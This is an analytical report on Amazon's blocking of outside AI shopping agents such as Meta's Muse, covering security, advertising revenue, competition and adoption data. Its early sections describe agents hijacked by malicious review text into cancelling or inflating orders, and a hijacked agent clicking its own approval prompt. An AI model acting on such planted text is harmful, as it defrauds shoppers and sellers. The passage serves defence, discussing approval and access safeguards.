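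The comparison with password managers is a good answer to much of the privacy complaint. If a customer is content for Meta to hold their Amazon password, it is hard to see why Amazon's objection should outweigh that choice. The comparison works less well for hijacking, because an agent reads product reviews and then decides what to do, which a password manager does not. Customers may also underestimate a risk that even the agents' makers can't measure well.

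Customers also can't accept a risk on behalf of other people. In the study by Wang, Li and colleagues, attacks aimed at sellers, including distorted reviews, malicious cancellations and inflated orders, succeeded more often than those aimed at shoppers. A seller who loses sales this way never chose to use the agent, and Amazon might have to deal with the returns. This risk to others is probably Amazon's best security argument, although the company has said much more in public about protecting customers.

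Educated Guesswork doubts that security alone explains the lawsuit, because ordinary browsers also have serious flaws and criminals have easier ways to steal from Amazon's customers, such as card fraud. This was reasonable given the attacks known in 2025, but it would be less convincing if attacks through reviews became easy and reliable.

Amazon's identification rule does little for safety by itself, since an agent that announces its name is just as easy to fool. But the rule would let Amazon treat the agent differently. For example, Amazon could suspend one version of Comet after researchers disclosed a flaw, or ask for extra confirmation before Comet places an order. Amazon can't easily do this while Comet looks like Chrome.

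### A total block or narrower safeguards

If the block works, a hijacked agent can't place orders in Amazon's store or read customers' accounts there, and text in Amazon's reviews can't hijack an agent. The block does nothing about phishing emails, attacks on other websites or logins that Meta has already stored. It may also send agents to riskier shops. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported that agents often fail to recognize convincing copies of real stores.

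Several measures would cost customers less:

| Concern | Narrower safeguard | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted orders | The customer confirms the product, total, address and delivery date | A poor product that looks like what the customer asked for |
| Many fraudulent orders in a short time | Limits on spending and on the number of orders | A single small fraud |
| A shared password | Permission that the customer gives on Amazon's own page and can withdraw | Misuse of whatever the permission allows |
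| Access to order history | Permission for the catalogue and basket only | Returns and repeat orders, which need the history |
| Malicious text in reviews | Amazon screens reviews and descriptions | New attacks that the screening does not recognize |

Amazon could base some of these on its Login with Amazon service, which already lets people sign in to other websites without giving those sites their Amazon password. To extend this approach to shopping, Amazon would have to add permissions for searching or ordering. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) advises retailers to improve authentication, fraud monitoring and controls on transaction speed, all of which could restrict agents without excluding them.

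Parisi cites an Ipsos report that most consumers want to approve every purchase an AI agent makes. Checkout approval also fits the "Agents Rule of Two", which Meta's own security staff proposed in *Practical AI Agent Security*. The rule is that an agent should normally have no more than two of these abilities in one session: processing untrusted content, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An agent that shops in a customer's Amazon account has all three, so under the rule it needs human supervision.

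The request for approval has to come from something the attacker can't control. If it appears on a web page, a hijacked local agent might click "yes", so it would be safer for Amazon to send it to the customer's phone. Muse's approval requests reach the user without passing through its AI model, which should stop a misled model from rewording them.

Approval is still a limited safeguard. Customers can catch a strange address or a price of $400, but they may not notice that a review has steered the agent from one $35 filter to another. Approval can also become a habit. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but people who almost always say yes can miss an exception. Muse could make fewer requests because, Axios reported, users can grant it permission for one task, transaction or period.

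Limited account access would protect privacy better than approval does, because an agent can't leak an order history it never receives. Amazon would have to build and maintain this access, and agent makers would have to use it instead of the ordinary website. A maker that disguised its agent to avoid the limits would give Amazon a much better reason for a total block. A serious unfixed flaw would too, but that block should end once the maker fixes it.

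## Amazon's commercial interests and its own shopping agents

Blocking all outside agents protects Amazon's revenue as well as its customers' accounts. When an outside agent does the shopping, Amazon still makes the sale, but it may lose advertising income, information about the customer and the chance to sell something else. Amazon also wants customers to use its own shopping agent.

### What Amazon loses when an agent shops

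A person who searches Amazon for a water filter sees sponsored listings, which sellers pay for, among the ordinary results. Retailers earn much bigger margins on ads than on goods, according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). A Muse user can order the filter without looking at the results page. Muse may read the sponsored listings, but Amazon says it has to exclude agents' views before billing advertisers.

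Koen Pauwels, a marketing professor, told Marketplace that agents are "typically more consistent and rational than we humans are", which would make ads less effective. Agents may be less rational than he suggests, since false claims in a product photograph easily swayed them in published tests. Katherine Black, a retail consultant, expects ads for agents to work more like an auction, where advertisers bid for inclusion or offer the lowest price. The money from such an auction would go to Amazon if it took place in Amazon's store, or to Meta if Meta ran it inside Muse.

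Goswami mentions add-on purchases as another reason retailers like Amazon want people on their pages. A customer who opens the app for a filter may notice a jug and buy that too, whereas an agent told to buy a filter will probably buy only that.

Amazon also learns from which products a customer opens, compares and rejects, and this information is useful for choosing later recommendations and ads. If Muse does the comparing, Amazon sees Muse's clicks and the final order, but the customer's reasons stay in a conversation on Meta's servers.

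The most serious loss for Amazon could be that customers no longer start their shopping there. Customers who open Amazon's app have already chosen the store, but an agent asked for a filter under $40 may find one elsewhere. Amazon would then have to compete for each order, and might have to pay the agent's maker for sending it customers, much as stores pay for ads on search engines.

These losses are probably still small. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that by late October more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse, over a quarter of its users had shopped with it, and the average purchase exceeded $200 (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). If 2.5 million people had each made one $200 purchase, they would have spent $500 million across all stores, less than 0.1% of Amazon's 2025 net sales. But Morgan Stanley thinks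 agents could account for 10% to 20% of US online spending by 2030 (Sunil, 2026, *AI shopping agents threaten Amazon and Walmart's lucrative advertising businesses*).

### The advertising revenue at stake

Amazon (2026) reported advertising revenue of $13.9 billion, $15.7 billion, $17.7 billion and $21.3 billion for the four quarters of 2025. That adds up to $68.6 billion, or nearly 10% of its net sales.

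If 5% of this advertising revenue depended on shopping that moved to agents, and the revenue fell in proportion, Amazon would lose about $3.4 billion of its $68.6 billion a year. Amazon does not publish its profit from ads. If nearly all the lost revenue had been profit, the loss would equal about 4% of the company's operating income for 2025, or about 10% excluding its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

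The true loss could be lower, because the $68.6 billion includes display and video ads, some of which have little to do with searches in the store. Advertisers might also pay more to reach the people who still visit. Andrew Lipsman, an independent analyst, told Marketplace that most people use AI to find products and then click "buy" themselves, so the visitors who see ads are more ready to spend.

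The figure could also be higher. Agents may take over the searches that attract the most advertising, such as "water filter", where the shopper has no brand in mind and many sellers want to be seen. Advertisers may also demand lower prices. Dan Marc, who runs an advertising platform for retailers, expects bigger discounts and thinks Amazon and Walmart will try to sign their largest advertisers to multiyear deals, Sunil writes. The 5% is also only an assumption. Using Morgan Stanley's forecast of 10% to 20% instead gives $6.9 billion to $13.7 billion, although the forecast covers only the US and Amazon sells ads worldwide.

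Amazon's recent results don't show whether outside agents are hurting its advertising business. Digital Commerce 360 reported that Amazon's advertising revenue grew 10.9% to $19.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Sunil describes this as the slowest growth in nearly four years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said outside agents were not the cause. He is probably right about Muse, which was in Amazon's store for only 12 days of that quarter. Sales growth in Amazon's online stores also slowed, from 10% at the end of 2025 to 2%. It is harder to rule out an effect from people who asked a chatbot for advice and then skipped Amazon's search results.

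When Amazon and Meta discussed admitting Muse, they talked mainly about search results and advertising. This suggests Amazon thinks it could manage the security risks if the two companies agreed on money and on who ranks the products. A commercial motive doesn't make Amazon's security concerns false, however.

### From Rufus to Alexa for Shopping

In 2024, Amazon launched Rufus, an AI shopping assistant in its app and on its website. Rufus began as a chatbot that summarized reviews and suggested products, and Amazon later let it make purchases. More than 300 million customers used it in 2025.

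On May 13, 2026, Amazon merged Rufus with Alexa+, its voice assistant, under the name Alexa for Shopping. PPC Land's *Amazon merges Rufus and Alexa into one shopping assistant* (2026) reports that any US customer can use it without a Prime membership or an Amazon device. Customers can start a conversation on an Echo speaker and continue it on a phone, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon unifies Alexa+ and Rufus under new ‘Alexa for Shopping’ brand*. Amazon has since added more than 100 functions, including editing shopping lists, answering questions about refunds, and pausing recurring deliveries.

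Amazon also made the assistant much more prominent. Customers had to click an icon to open Rufus, but Alexa for Shopping can answer queries typed into the ordinary search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). In October 2026, Amazon claimed that over 400 million customers had used the assistant in a year. That figure may include customers who only searched for a product and received an AI answer, whereas Muse's 10 million users had to set up the agent.

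Amazon's spending figures also need caution. Rufus users were about 60% more likely to complete a purchase, and US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who don't. The assistant may persuade people to buy more, but people who have already decided on a large purchase may also be more likely to consult it. Amazon credited Rufus with nearly $12 billion in additional annualized sales but did not explain in its results how it reached that number.

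Amazon's own assistant may also reduce the number of products that shoppers see. EcomCrew's *Amazon Retires Rufus and Launches Alexa for Shopping* (2026) cites research by Workflow Labs, which found that Rufus typically named about five products, where a search page would list 50. But Amazon can sell ads inside its assistant's AI-generated answers, called Sponsored Prompts, and has charged advertisers for clicks on them since March 25, 2026. It also keeps the browsing data, and shoppers still start their searches on Amazon. What Amazon could lose from AI shopping therefore depends largely on who owns the agent.

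### How Buy for Me works

Amazon also uses its own agent to buy from other companies' stores. Its Shop Direct program lists products from independent websites among Amazon's search results, and some of these listings have a "Buy for Me" button. The Decoder explains that when a customer presses it, Amazon's agent sends encrypted payment and delivery details to the outside shop, which ships the order. In February 2026, Amazon said the feature could buy tens of millions of items.

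Many merchants learned of the program only when orders arrived. Around Christmas 2025, Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, noticed purchases from odd email addresses. She didn't mind at first, because they were sales. Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reported that customers then complained because Amazon's automatically generated listings did not always match her products.

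Amanda Stewart, founder of the children's clothing brand Mochi Kids, checked Amazon after seeing an Instagram video by another merchant, Angie Chua, who was getting orders from Amazon customers through her Shopify store. Stewart found 4,000 of her own products listed. She had received about 16 orders through Buy for Me since November. Chua and four more merchants told Modern Retail (2026) that they objected to Amazon listing their products without permission.

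Some of these merchants had deliberately avoided Amazon. Emi Moon, who sells digital art, told reporters that she didn't want people to associate her brand with the company. She thought Amazon should ask merchants before including them rather than leave them to opt out afterwards, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Amazon replied that it was still testing both programs, that participation was optional, and that it had received positive feedback. It told GeekWire that the programs help customers find products Amazon doesn't sell and bring merchants extra sales. Merchants can leave by sending an email. Amazon also says it checks prices and stock and does not use AI to create the product images, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon’s “Buy for Me” Feature Draws Scrutiny From Independent Sellers*.

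### Buy for Me and Amazon's rules for others

Value Added Resource's *Amazon's “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash* reported that Juozas Kaziukėnas, the analyst who spotted Amazon's robots.txt changes, had pointed out the contrast between Buy For Me and Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. IBTimes UK's *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy* accused Amazon of doing what it condemns in others, but on a far larger scale. The accusation is partly fair.

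| Point | What Amazon expects of outside agents | What Buy for Me does |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The agent's name in every web request | Orders come from buyforme.amazon email addresses |
| Consent | The store decides whether to take part | Merchants say Amazon listed their products without asking |
| Opting out | The agent stays away once Amazon asks | Amazon removes a merchant's products after an email |
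| Customer accounts | No undisclosed access to account pages or past orders | Amazon passes on the details needed for one order |
| Accuracy | Correct prices and delivery estimates | Merchants report mismatched and sold-out listings |

Merchants can tell from the email address on a Buy for Me order that it came from Amazon, which is more identification than Amazon says it received from Comet or Muse. But merchants see the address only after the purchase, while Amazon requires outside agents to give their name in each request. It is not clear what user-agent string Buy for Me sends when it visits a shop.

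The double standard is clearest on consent. Amazon says agents should respect a business's decision about whether to participate, yet Buy for Me started with merchants who had made no such decision. Amazon also copied their catalogues into its own store, which Comet does not do when it buys a filter for one customer. In March 2026, Amazon began accepting product feeds from three companies that manage merchants' listings, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon’s Shop Direct Expansion Catches Sellers Off Guard*. A feed can make the listed prices and stock more accurate, but it solves the consent problem only if the merchant agrees to this use of it.

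Amazon handles opt-outs better than Meta and Perplexity, and could argue that it respects a store's refusal while they did not. It removed Chua's products when she asked, whereas Meta reportedly refused to remove Amazon from Muse, and Perplexity continued after repeated complaints. But a small merchant has to discover the listing before it can opt out, and it has far fewer means than Amazon of detecting and blocking an agent.

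The complaint about customer accounts seems to apply least to Buy for Me. Amazon forwards messages between shopper and merchant through relay addresses, which suggests that its agent checks out without using the shopper's existing account with the merchant. The relay addresses are better for the shopper's privacy, but they also keep the shopper's real email address from the merchant, and some merchants object that Amazon is coming between them and their customers. Amazon had a similar worry about Muse in its talks with Meta.

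### What Jassy has said about outside agents

Jassy has repeatedly said that he expects Amazon to work with outside agents. On October 30, 2025, a day before Amazon sent Perplexity its cease-and-desist letter, he told analysts that Amazon was talking to some agent makers, as Modern Retail's *Amazon CEO expects to ‘find ways’ to partner* (2025) reported. He named two conditions, a better experience for customers and "the right exchange of value", according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*.

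He complained on the same call that outside agents had no personalization or shopping history, and that their prices and delivery estimates were often wrong. The complaint about history is in tension with Amazon's later objection to Muse reading past orders in customers' accounts. Amazon could resolve this by letting customers share their order history through an official interface.

In February 2026, Jassy predicted that many customers would choose a retailer's own agent over a "horizontal agent", his term for a general assistant that works across many stores. According to CX Dive, he argued that people want a wide selection, low prices, fast delivery and a retailer they can trust. Most of these are reasons to buy from Amazon through any agent, so they don't show that customers would prefer Amazon's own.

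By April he was comparing outside agents to the early search engines that sent shoppers to online stores, according to GeekWire's *Amazon unifies Alexa+ and Rufus as AI rivals move into online shopping* (2026). PYMNTS's *Amazon Says Rufus Gives It an Edge in Agentic Commerce Race* reported that he confirmed talks with the agents' makers were continuing. The comparison to search engines could work against Amazon, since they later charged stores a great deal for visitors.

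On October 29, 2026, about five weeks after Amazon blocked Muse, Jassy said that few customers shopped through outside agents because the experience was "still not great". Amazon's block is one reason so few people use them in its store. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Jassy as expecting Alexa for Shopping to be "the primary shopping agent customers use to shop Amazon". He still anticipated working with horizontal agents.

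After a year of such statements, Amazon does not appear to have admitted any outside shopping agent to its store, and it has not published terms for admission. "Exchange of value" could mean a fee per order, a share of the agent maker's advertising income, access to data, or a promise to show Amazon's sponsored products. Each would affect shoppers differently. A promise to show sponsored products, for example, could make the agent's recommendations less independent.

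### Amazon's business with the agents' makers

Amazon does a lot of business with the companies whose agents it excludes. On November 3, 2025, the day before Amazon sued Perplexity, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing power from AWS over seven years. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in it, $15 billion at first and the rest if certain conditions were met.

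Amazon had announced a new AWS agreement with Perplexity earlier that month, in the same results that contain its advertising revenue. Perplexity was therefore both Amazon's customer and its opponent in court. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) also listed AWS agreements with OpenAI and Meta.

None of these deals is known to let an agent shop in Amazon's store. AWS earns money when an agent's maker rents its computers, whichever store the agent visits, so Amazon can profit from the growth of shopping agents while its retail business resists them. Amazon's investment in OpenAI gives it a direct interest in that company's success. That might make a shopping deal between them easier to reach, but it could also raise suspicions of favouritism if Amazon admitted OpenAI's agents and still excluded Meta's.

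### The competition argument

Critics can argue that Amazon is using its control of a very large store to protect its own agent. A customer who prefers Muse but wants Amazon's selection and delivery can't use Muse to shop there, so Alexa for Shopping faces little competition for orders placed on Amazon. Customers who get used to Alexa for Shopping may not try another agent elsewhere.

The blocks could also reduce competition between stores. An independent agent can compare Amazon's price for a filter with other shops' prices and buy the cheapest. Shop Direct and Buy for Me are a limited substitute, because Amazon describes them as a way to find products its store doesn't sell. They give customers more choice, but they are not designed to show when another shop sells the same filter for less.

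Amazon's main answer is that agents should respect a store's decision about taking part, which it repeated to Reuters in November 2026, according to Sunil. Jassy adds that Amazon's assistant is more useful because it already knows a customer's purchases, address and payment details. The consent argument explains why a store might want a right to refuse, but not how refusing affects competition. Jassy's argument would be more persuasive if customers could compare the agents in Amazon's store. If they would choose Alexa for Shopping anyway, Amazon has less to lose from admitting Muse.

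Amazon's stronger defence is that it has not shut its rivals out of the market. Muse gained more than 10 million users despite the block, and other large retailers have welcomed the agent. Customers can also shop elsewhere without much trouble, at least for products like water filters.

A US antitrust claim would face two main difficulties. The plaintiff would have to define a market and show that Amazon has monopoly power in it. It would also have to overcome the general rule that even a monopolist may choose whom it deals with. The Supreme Court recognized an exception in *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985), where a company hurt its smaller rival by ending their joint ski pass, which had apparently been profitable. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court said that *Aspen Skiing* was at or near the limit of antitrust liability. Amazon had no such arrangement with Perplexity or Meta.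 A plaintiff might reply that the agents' makers are not asking Amazon for a partnership, and that Amazon is restricting how its own customers may shop.

The US Federal Trade Commission and a group of states filed the best-known antitrust case against Amazon in September 2023. They accused Amazon of punishing sellers who offered lower prices on other websites, and of making sellers use its delivery services to qualify for Prime. They also complained that Amazon crowded its search results with paid ads, which an independent agent could help shoppers avoid. The original complaint can't have covered the blocks on outside agents, because Perplexity did not release Comet until July 2025. The commission or another plaintiff could still challenge the blocks in a later filing, and Jassy's prediction that Alexa for Shopping will be the primary agent on Amazon might then become evidence about the company's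 motives.

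## Effects on shoppers, agent makers and other retailers

Many companies, including Amazon, turn AI shopping agents away. Stenlund (2026) judges in the Swedish news article *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* that Amazon has gone furthest. How much its blocks matter depends on which other stores an agent can use and how many people want an agent to buy things for them.

### How many stores shut agents out

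Human Forward tested 200 websites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not let an AI assistant complete a purchase, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎来“黑五”大考* (2026). The article does not name any assistant or explain how Human Forward chose the sites and what it counted as a refusal. An assistant can fail at a checkout because the store bans agents, an ordinary bot filter blocks it, or it can't work the page. If the test counted all of these as refusals, fewer than half of the stores may have excluded agents on purpose.

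Stores' published policies suggest a much lower figure. D3 Research scanned websites' robots.txt files and found that 693 sites, about one in eight of those with readable policies, blocked at least one agent that can shop or act for a customer, eCommerceNews US reported. It also found that 73% of sites had no written rules for AI traffic. Doss' *Who's Letting the Bots Shop?* looked at the crawlers that supply shopping assistants with information. About a tenth of major retailers and 23% of marketplaces blocked them, and Amazon banned more of them than any other company in the study.

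The two kinds of figures can both be right, because the sites D3 Research studied included companies such as Nvidia that are not mainly retailers, and robots.txt doesn't show which stores use technical blocks. Stores may also block agents unintentionally. In November 2025 the AI agency Time Under Tension tested 11 large Australian retailers and found that some did, according to AdNews' *Retailers unprepared for AI shopping agents* (2025).

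Stenlund names eBay, United Airlines and the department store chain Kohl's among the companies that restrict or block agents. Kohl's is on this list even though its chief executive, Michael Bender, said in October 2026 that agentic commerce attracted shoppers who spent more than average. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) quotes several retail executives who want to be ready for agents, although agents bring in few sales so far.

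Walmart announced a partnership with Google early in 2026 to let people find and buy Walmart products through Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Target's customers can describe an occasion to ChatGPT, get product suggestions and buy the items in a single checkout. Goswami reported that Shopify welcomed Muse in the same month that Amazon banned it.

Walmart and Target have each made an arrangement with a particular AI company, but that doesn't give every agent access. Muse, for example, might still fail on Walmart's ordinary website. Even an agent with access can be of limited use. Hunt (2026), in *Your Store Is 'Agent-Ready' By Default, We Tested 122 Shopify Stores*, found that agents could build a checkout in the stores but could not answer basic questions about delivery or cancellation. A shopper who needs a water filter by Friday would have to look up the delivery date themselves.

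### How much agents buy

The consulting firm Bain & Company estimates that AI agents account for 0.4% of the world's online transactions, Stenlund writes. 凤凰网 puts their share of online spending at 0.2%. These figures imply that an agent's typical order is about half the size of an ordinary online order. Meta says Muse's average purchase exceeds $200, so Muse's customers spend more per order than users of the agents behind the estimate, unless ordinary orders average around $400. It is unclear whether the 0.4% includes purchases through stores' own assistants.

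Stripe, the payments company behind the Link wallet, recorded $20 million in purchases by agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe processed over the same period a year earlier. Many of Stripe's payments have nothing to do with retail, so this percentage gives a sense of scale but is a poor estimate of agents' share of shopping.

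Sales through agents are growing fast from this low level. According to Stripe data reported in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026), spending through agents was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the previous Friday, and a third of the people who shopped with agents were doing so for the first time. People also spend more on Black Friday without agents, so only part of that rise reflects new interest in them.

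Adobe's figures, which often appear beside these, instead measure the traffic that AI services send to retail websites. Much of it comes from people who follow a link from a chatbot and then shop for themselves. 凤凰网 reports that this traffic to US sites doubled on Thanksgiving 2026 from a year before, while total online spending rose 10.4% to $7.1 billion. Marketplace, citing early Adobe data, reports an increase of more than 150%, perhaps for a different period. Wahba writes that Bain found AI assistants supply less than 1% of retailers' web traffic.

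Meta's figures for Muse are harder to reconcile with Stripe's. If the roughly 2.5 million people who shopped with Muse in its first six weeks had each bought one thing for $200, they would have spent about $12 million a day. Stripe saw only about $5 million a day from all agents on one of the busiest weekends of the year. Muse may have ways to pay besides Link, which could explain the difference. Meta's count may also include people who only asked Muse to compare products.

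Forecasts are far higher than any of these numbers. McKinsey and ICSC, a trade association for shopping centers, estimate that US sales through agents could reach $1 trillion in 2030.

### Visa's test of 22 models

In November 2026 the card company Visa published a test of how well AI models shop for customers who don't say exactly what they want. In one task, a customer wants a new television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended, but doesn't give a budget. The model has to learn the budget through conversation, along with which video formats the television must support and whether it has to be good for games. If no product fits, the model should buy nothing.

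Visa (2026) tested 22 models from 12 developers on 15 such tasks, with three attempts at each, and the models failed 42.8% of the 990 runs. A week later, Visa's Taiwanese announcement put the rate at 43.4%, according to 蘇 (2026), in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*. The difference is only about six runs, but neither announcement explains it.

Each model passed between 13 and 37 of its 45 runs. Gemini and Muse scored highest, according to *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), so poor shopping skills are not an obvious reason for singling Muse out. But the models were inconsistent, passing all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time.

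The model still bought something in 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs. Stenlund describes these as purchases that did not meet the customer's requirements. That is too strong, because Visa also counted a run as failed if the model bought a product without finding out everything the customer needed, and such a product might suit the customer by luck. The true rate of unsuitable purchases is therefore below 23%.

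Visa left checkout, payment and order placement out of the test but plans to add them later. Stores could not block the models, and the models did not have to log in or deal with CAPTCHAs. The announcement also includes no pass rate for people, who sometimes buy the wrong product too. The tasks were deliberately hard, and agents would probably be more reliable at reordering a filter the customer has bought before, which requires no guessing about needs.

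### Blocking, errors and distrust

Blocking can only partly explain why agents' share of online orders is as low as 0.4%. If stores that block agents receive half of all online orders, and agents would win the same share there as they do in stores that allow them, removing every block would double agents' overall share to 0.8%. The table gives results under other assumptions.

| Share of online orders at stores that block agents | Agents' share if every store admitted them |
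|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 4.0% |

The calculation doesn't account for people who buy most things on Amazon and may never set up an agent that can't shop there, which would also keep them from using one in other stores. It also assumes that a blocked order disappears. If shoppers instead send their agents to another store, removing the blocks would add fewer orders than the table suggests.

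Some retailers cooperated with OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT. Walmart offered 200,000 products through it and found that shoppers were only a third as likely to complete a purchase there as on its own website, according to Crazy Egg's *We Tested 120+ AI Shopping Prompts*. Only about 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants started selling through it before OpenAI withdrew the feature in March 2026.

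Melissa Bridgeford, who runs the rival agent maker Wizard Commerce, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had mishandled the project and that its change of plan caused Walmart to leave. Regardless of which company gave up first, sales were disappointing even though the stores had not blocked the agent. The comparison is imperfect because people chatting about products may be less ready to buy than people who have gone to Walmart's website. Instant Checkout also ended six months before Muse appeared.

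Surveys point to distrust as a larger obstacle. Visa found in September 2026 that 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them. *Consumers trust AI to advise, but don’t consent to it purchasing* (Vartabedian, 2026) describes a survey by the payments software company ACI Worldwide, which similarly found that people use AI to find deals but won't let it decide what to buy. Before Thanksgiving weekend, 59% of US consumers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping, according to NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026), but very few of them are likely to have let an agent pay.

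Some of this distrust is a sensible response to errors. Consumers reject about six in ten products that AI assistants suggest, according to *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026). Rejecting a suggestion takes a few seconds, but if an agent had already bought the product, the shopper would have to return it.

Distrust can't fully explain the low share, however, because 23% is more than 50 times agents' share of transactions. Many people who would trust an agent haven't used one yet, or use one only occasionally. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology" in December. Its newness and shoppers' reluctance to hand over payment probably explain more of the low share than blocking does. Blocking would matter more if those obstacles shrank.

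### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Another reason for shoppers to hesitate is that the companies involved have no common rule for who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If an agent orders a $900 television without the format the customer needs, the loss could fall on the customer, the store, the card company or the agent's maker.

| Company | Its rule | What it means for the shopper |
|---|---|---|
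| Best Buy | An agent's purchase counts as the customer's own, and the store is not responsible for the agent's errors | The shopper bears the loss, apart from any ordinary right to return the product |
| American Express | It plans to protect customers against wrong charges on eligible purchases by registered agents | The card company may pay, if both the agent and the purchase qualify |
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents may not act for its customers | The shopper breaks the bank's rules by using one, and may find it harder to recover money |

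Best Buy's and American Express's policies are compatible. If a customer's registered agent used an American Express card to buy the wrong television at Best Buy, the store could keep its sale while American Express refunded the customer. If the agent were unregistered, the customer might have to pay. JPMorgan's rule seems mainly to govern who may operate a customer's accounts, and it is unclear from the reports whether it also covers an agent that types a Chase card number into a store's checkout.

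US law gives shoppers limited protection from an agent's purchases. It caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges at $50, but if a customer told an agent to buy a television, the charge is hard to call unauthorized, even if the agent chose badly. The case is more difficult if a criminal hijacked the agent, because the customer gave the agent the card but never wanted the purchase. Until courts or regulators settle this, customers depend on voluntary protection such as American Express's plan or the purchase protections in Stripe's Link.

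American Express's condition that agents register could also influence agent makers, because registering lets them offer users protection against mistakes. Amazon demands that agents identify themselves but promises nothing in return. A maker whose agent hides from stores may find it awkward to be open with card companies, since a store could ask those companies which agent made a payment.

### What the blocks cost shoppers and agent makers

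Shoppers lose some of the benefit of comparison. Stenlund warns that people who let an assistant search for them may not see the full range of products, because it can't search every store. The loss is worse if shoppers don't know about it, so an agent that reports the best filter under $40 should also report that it couldn't check Amazon.

The block barely affects shoppers who only want advice, because they can place the Amazon order themselves in a minute or two. It has a greater effect on those who wanted an agent to handle the whole task, and on people who find shopping websites hard to use, such as some blind shoppers.

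Failed purchases can also waste shoppers' time. Muse once failed to buy windscreen wipers from AutoZone, a car parts chain, and after 17 hours suggested that the user personally order them from Amazon, 凤凰网 reported. It isn't clear whether AutoZone had blocked Muse or Muse had made a mistake.

Agents cost more to run than chatbots, but Muse is free for most users. Landymore writes that Meta hopes to offset the cost with transaction fees from online checkouts. When a store blocks Muse, Meta earns no fee but still pays for the computing used in the attempt. Blocks by large stores therefore make a free agent harder to sustain, and could push its maker towards subscriptions or advertising.

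Smaller agent makers may suffer more. Google could offer Walmart access to Gemini's many users, and OpenAI could offer Target access to ChatGPT's, but a startup with 50,000 users has much less to offer. If stores admit only agents whose makers have signed an agreement, shoppers may end up choosing among a few very large companies' agents, even though the stores did not intend to protect those companies from competition.

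### Whether sales have moved to Amazon's rivals

No published data show that Amazon's blocks have moved sales to other stores. The most suggestive figure comes from Shopify, which said agents' sales on Black Friday 2026 were 3.3 times those of a year earlier. Ehsan (2026), in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*, points out that nobody has put a dollar figure on these sales. The increase could be large or too small to matter much to Amazon, such as a rise from $1 million to $3.3 million.

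The increase also has other explanations. Muse launched after Black Friday 2025, and Shopify opened its shopping interface to more agents in October 2026. Both changes would have raised agents' sales in Shopify stores even if Amazon had allowed every agent.

A block moves a sale to another store only if the customer cares more about using the agent than about using the original store, and the evidence from individual cases is mixed. When ChatGPT Agent could not shop on Amazon, TechRadar's reporter had it buy the same pet treats from PetSmart, but this was a test, and a real customer might have gone back to Amazon and ordered by hand. In the AutoZone case, the agent sent its user to Amazon.

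Amazon could measure this for its own customers, because it knows which accounts saw the notice about unauthorized agents and could check how many of them ordered a similar product within a day or two. If nearly all did, the block slightly inconvenienced those customers, and Amazon lost almost no sales. Meta could compare requests that named Amazon before and after September 20 to see how many ended in a purchase from another store, although it would miss orders that users later placed themselves.

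Card companies could track spending both at Amazon and at other stores. They would compare how Muse users' spending at Amazon changed after the block with how it changed for similar customers without Muse. Suppose, as an invented example, that Muse users' weekly spending at Amazon fell from $60 to $54 while the other group's fell from $60 to $58. The extra $4 fall would be an estimate of the block's effect, and the companies could then check whether Muse users' spending at other stores rose by a similar amount.

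Muse's brief access to Amazon complicates such a comparison, because a fall in its users' Amazon spending might come from Muse suggesting other stores rather than from the block. A better test would be possible if Amazon and Meta reached an agreement and admitted Muse to some customers' accounts before others. If Amazon chose the first group at random, any later difference in where the two groups shopped would show the block's effect.
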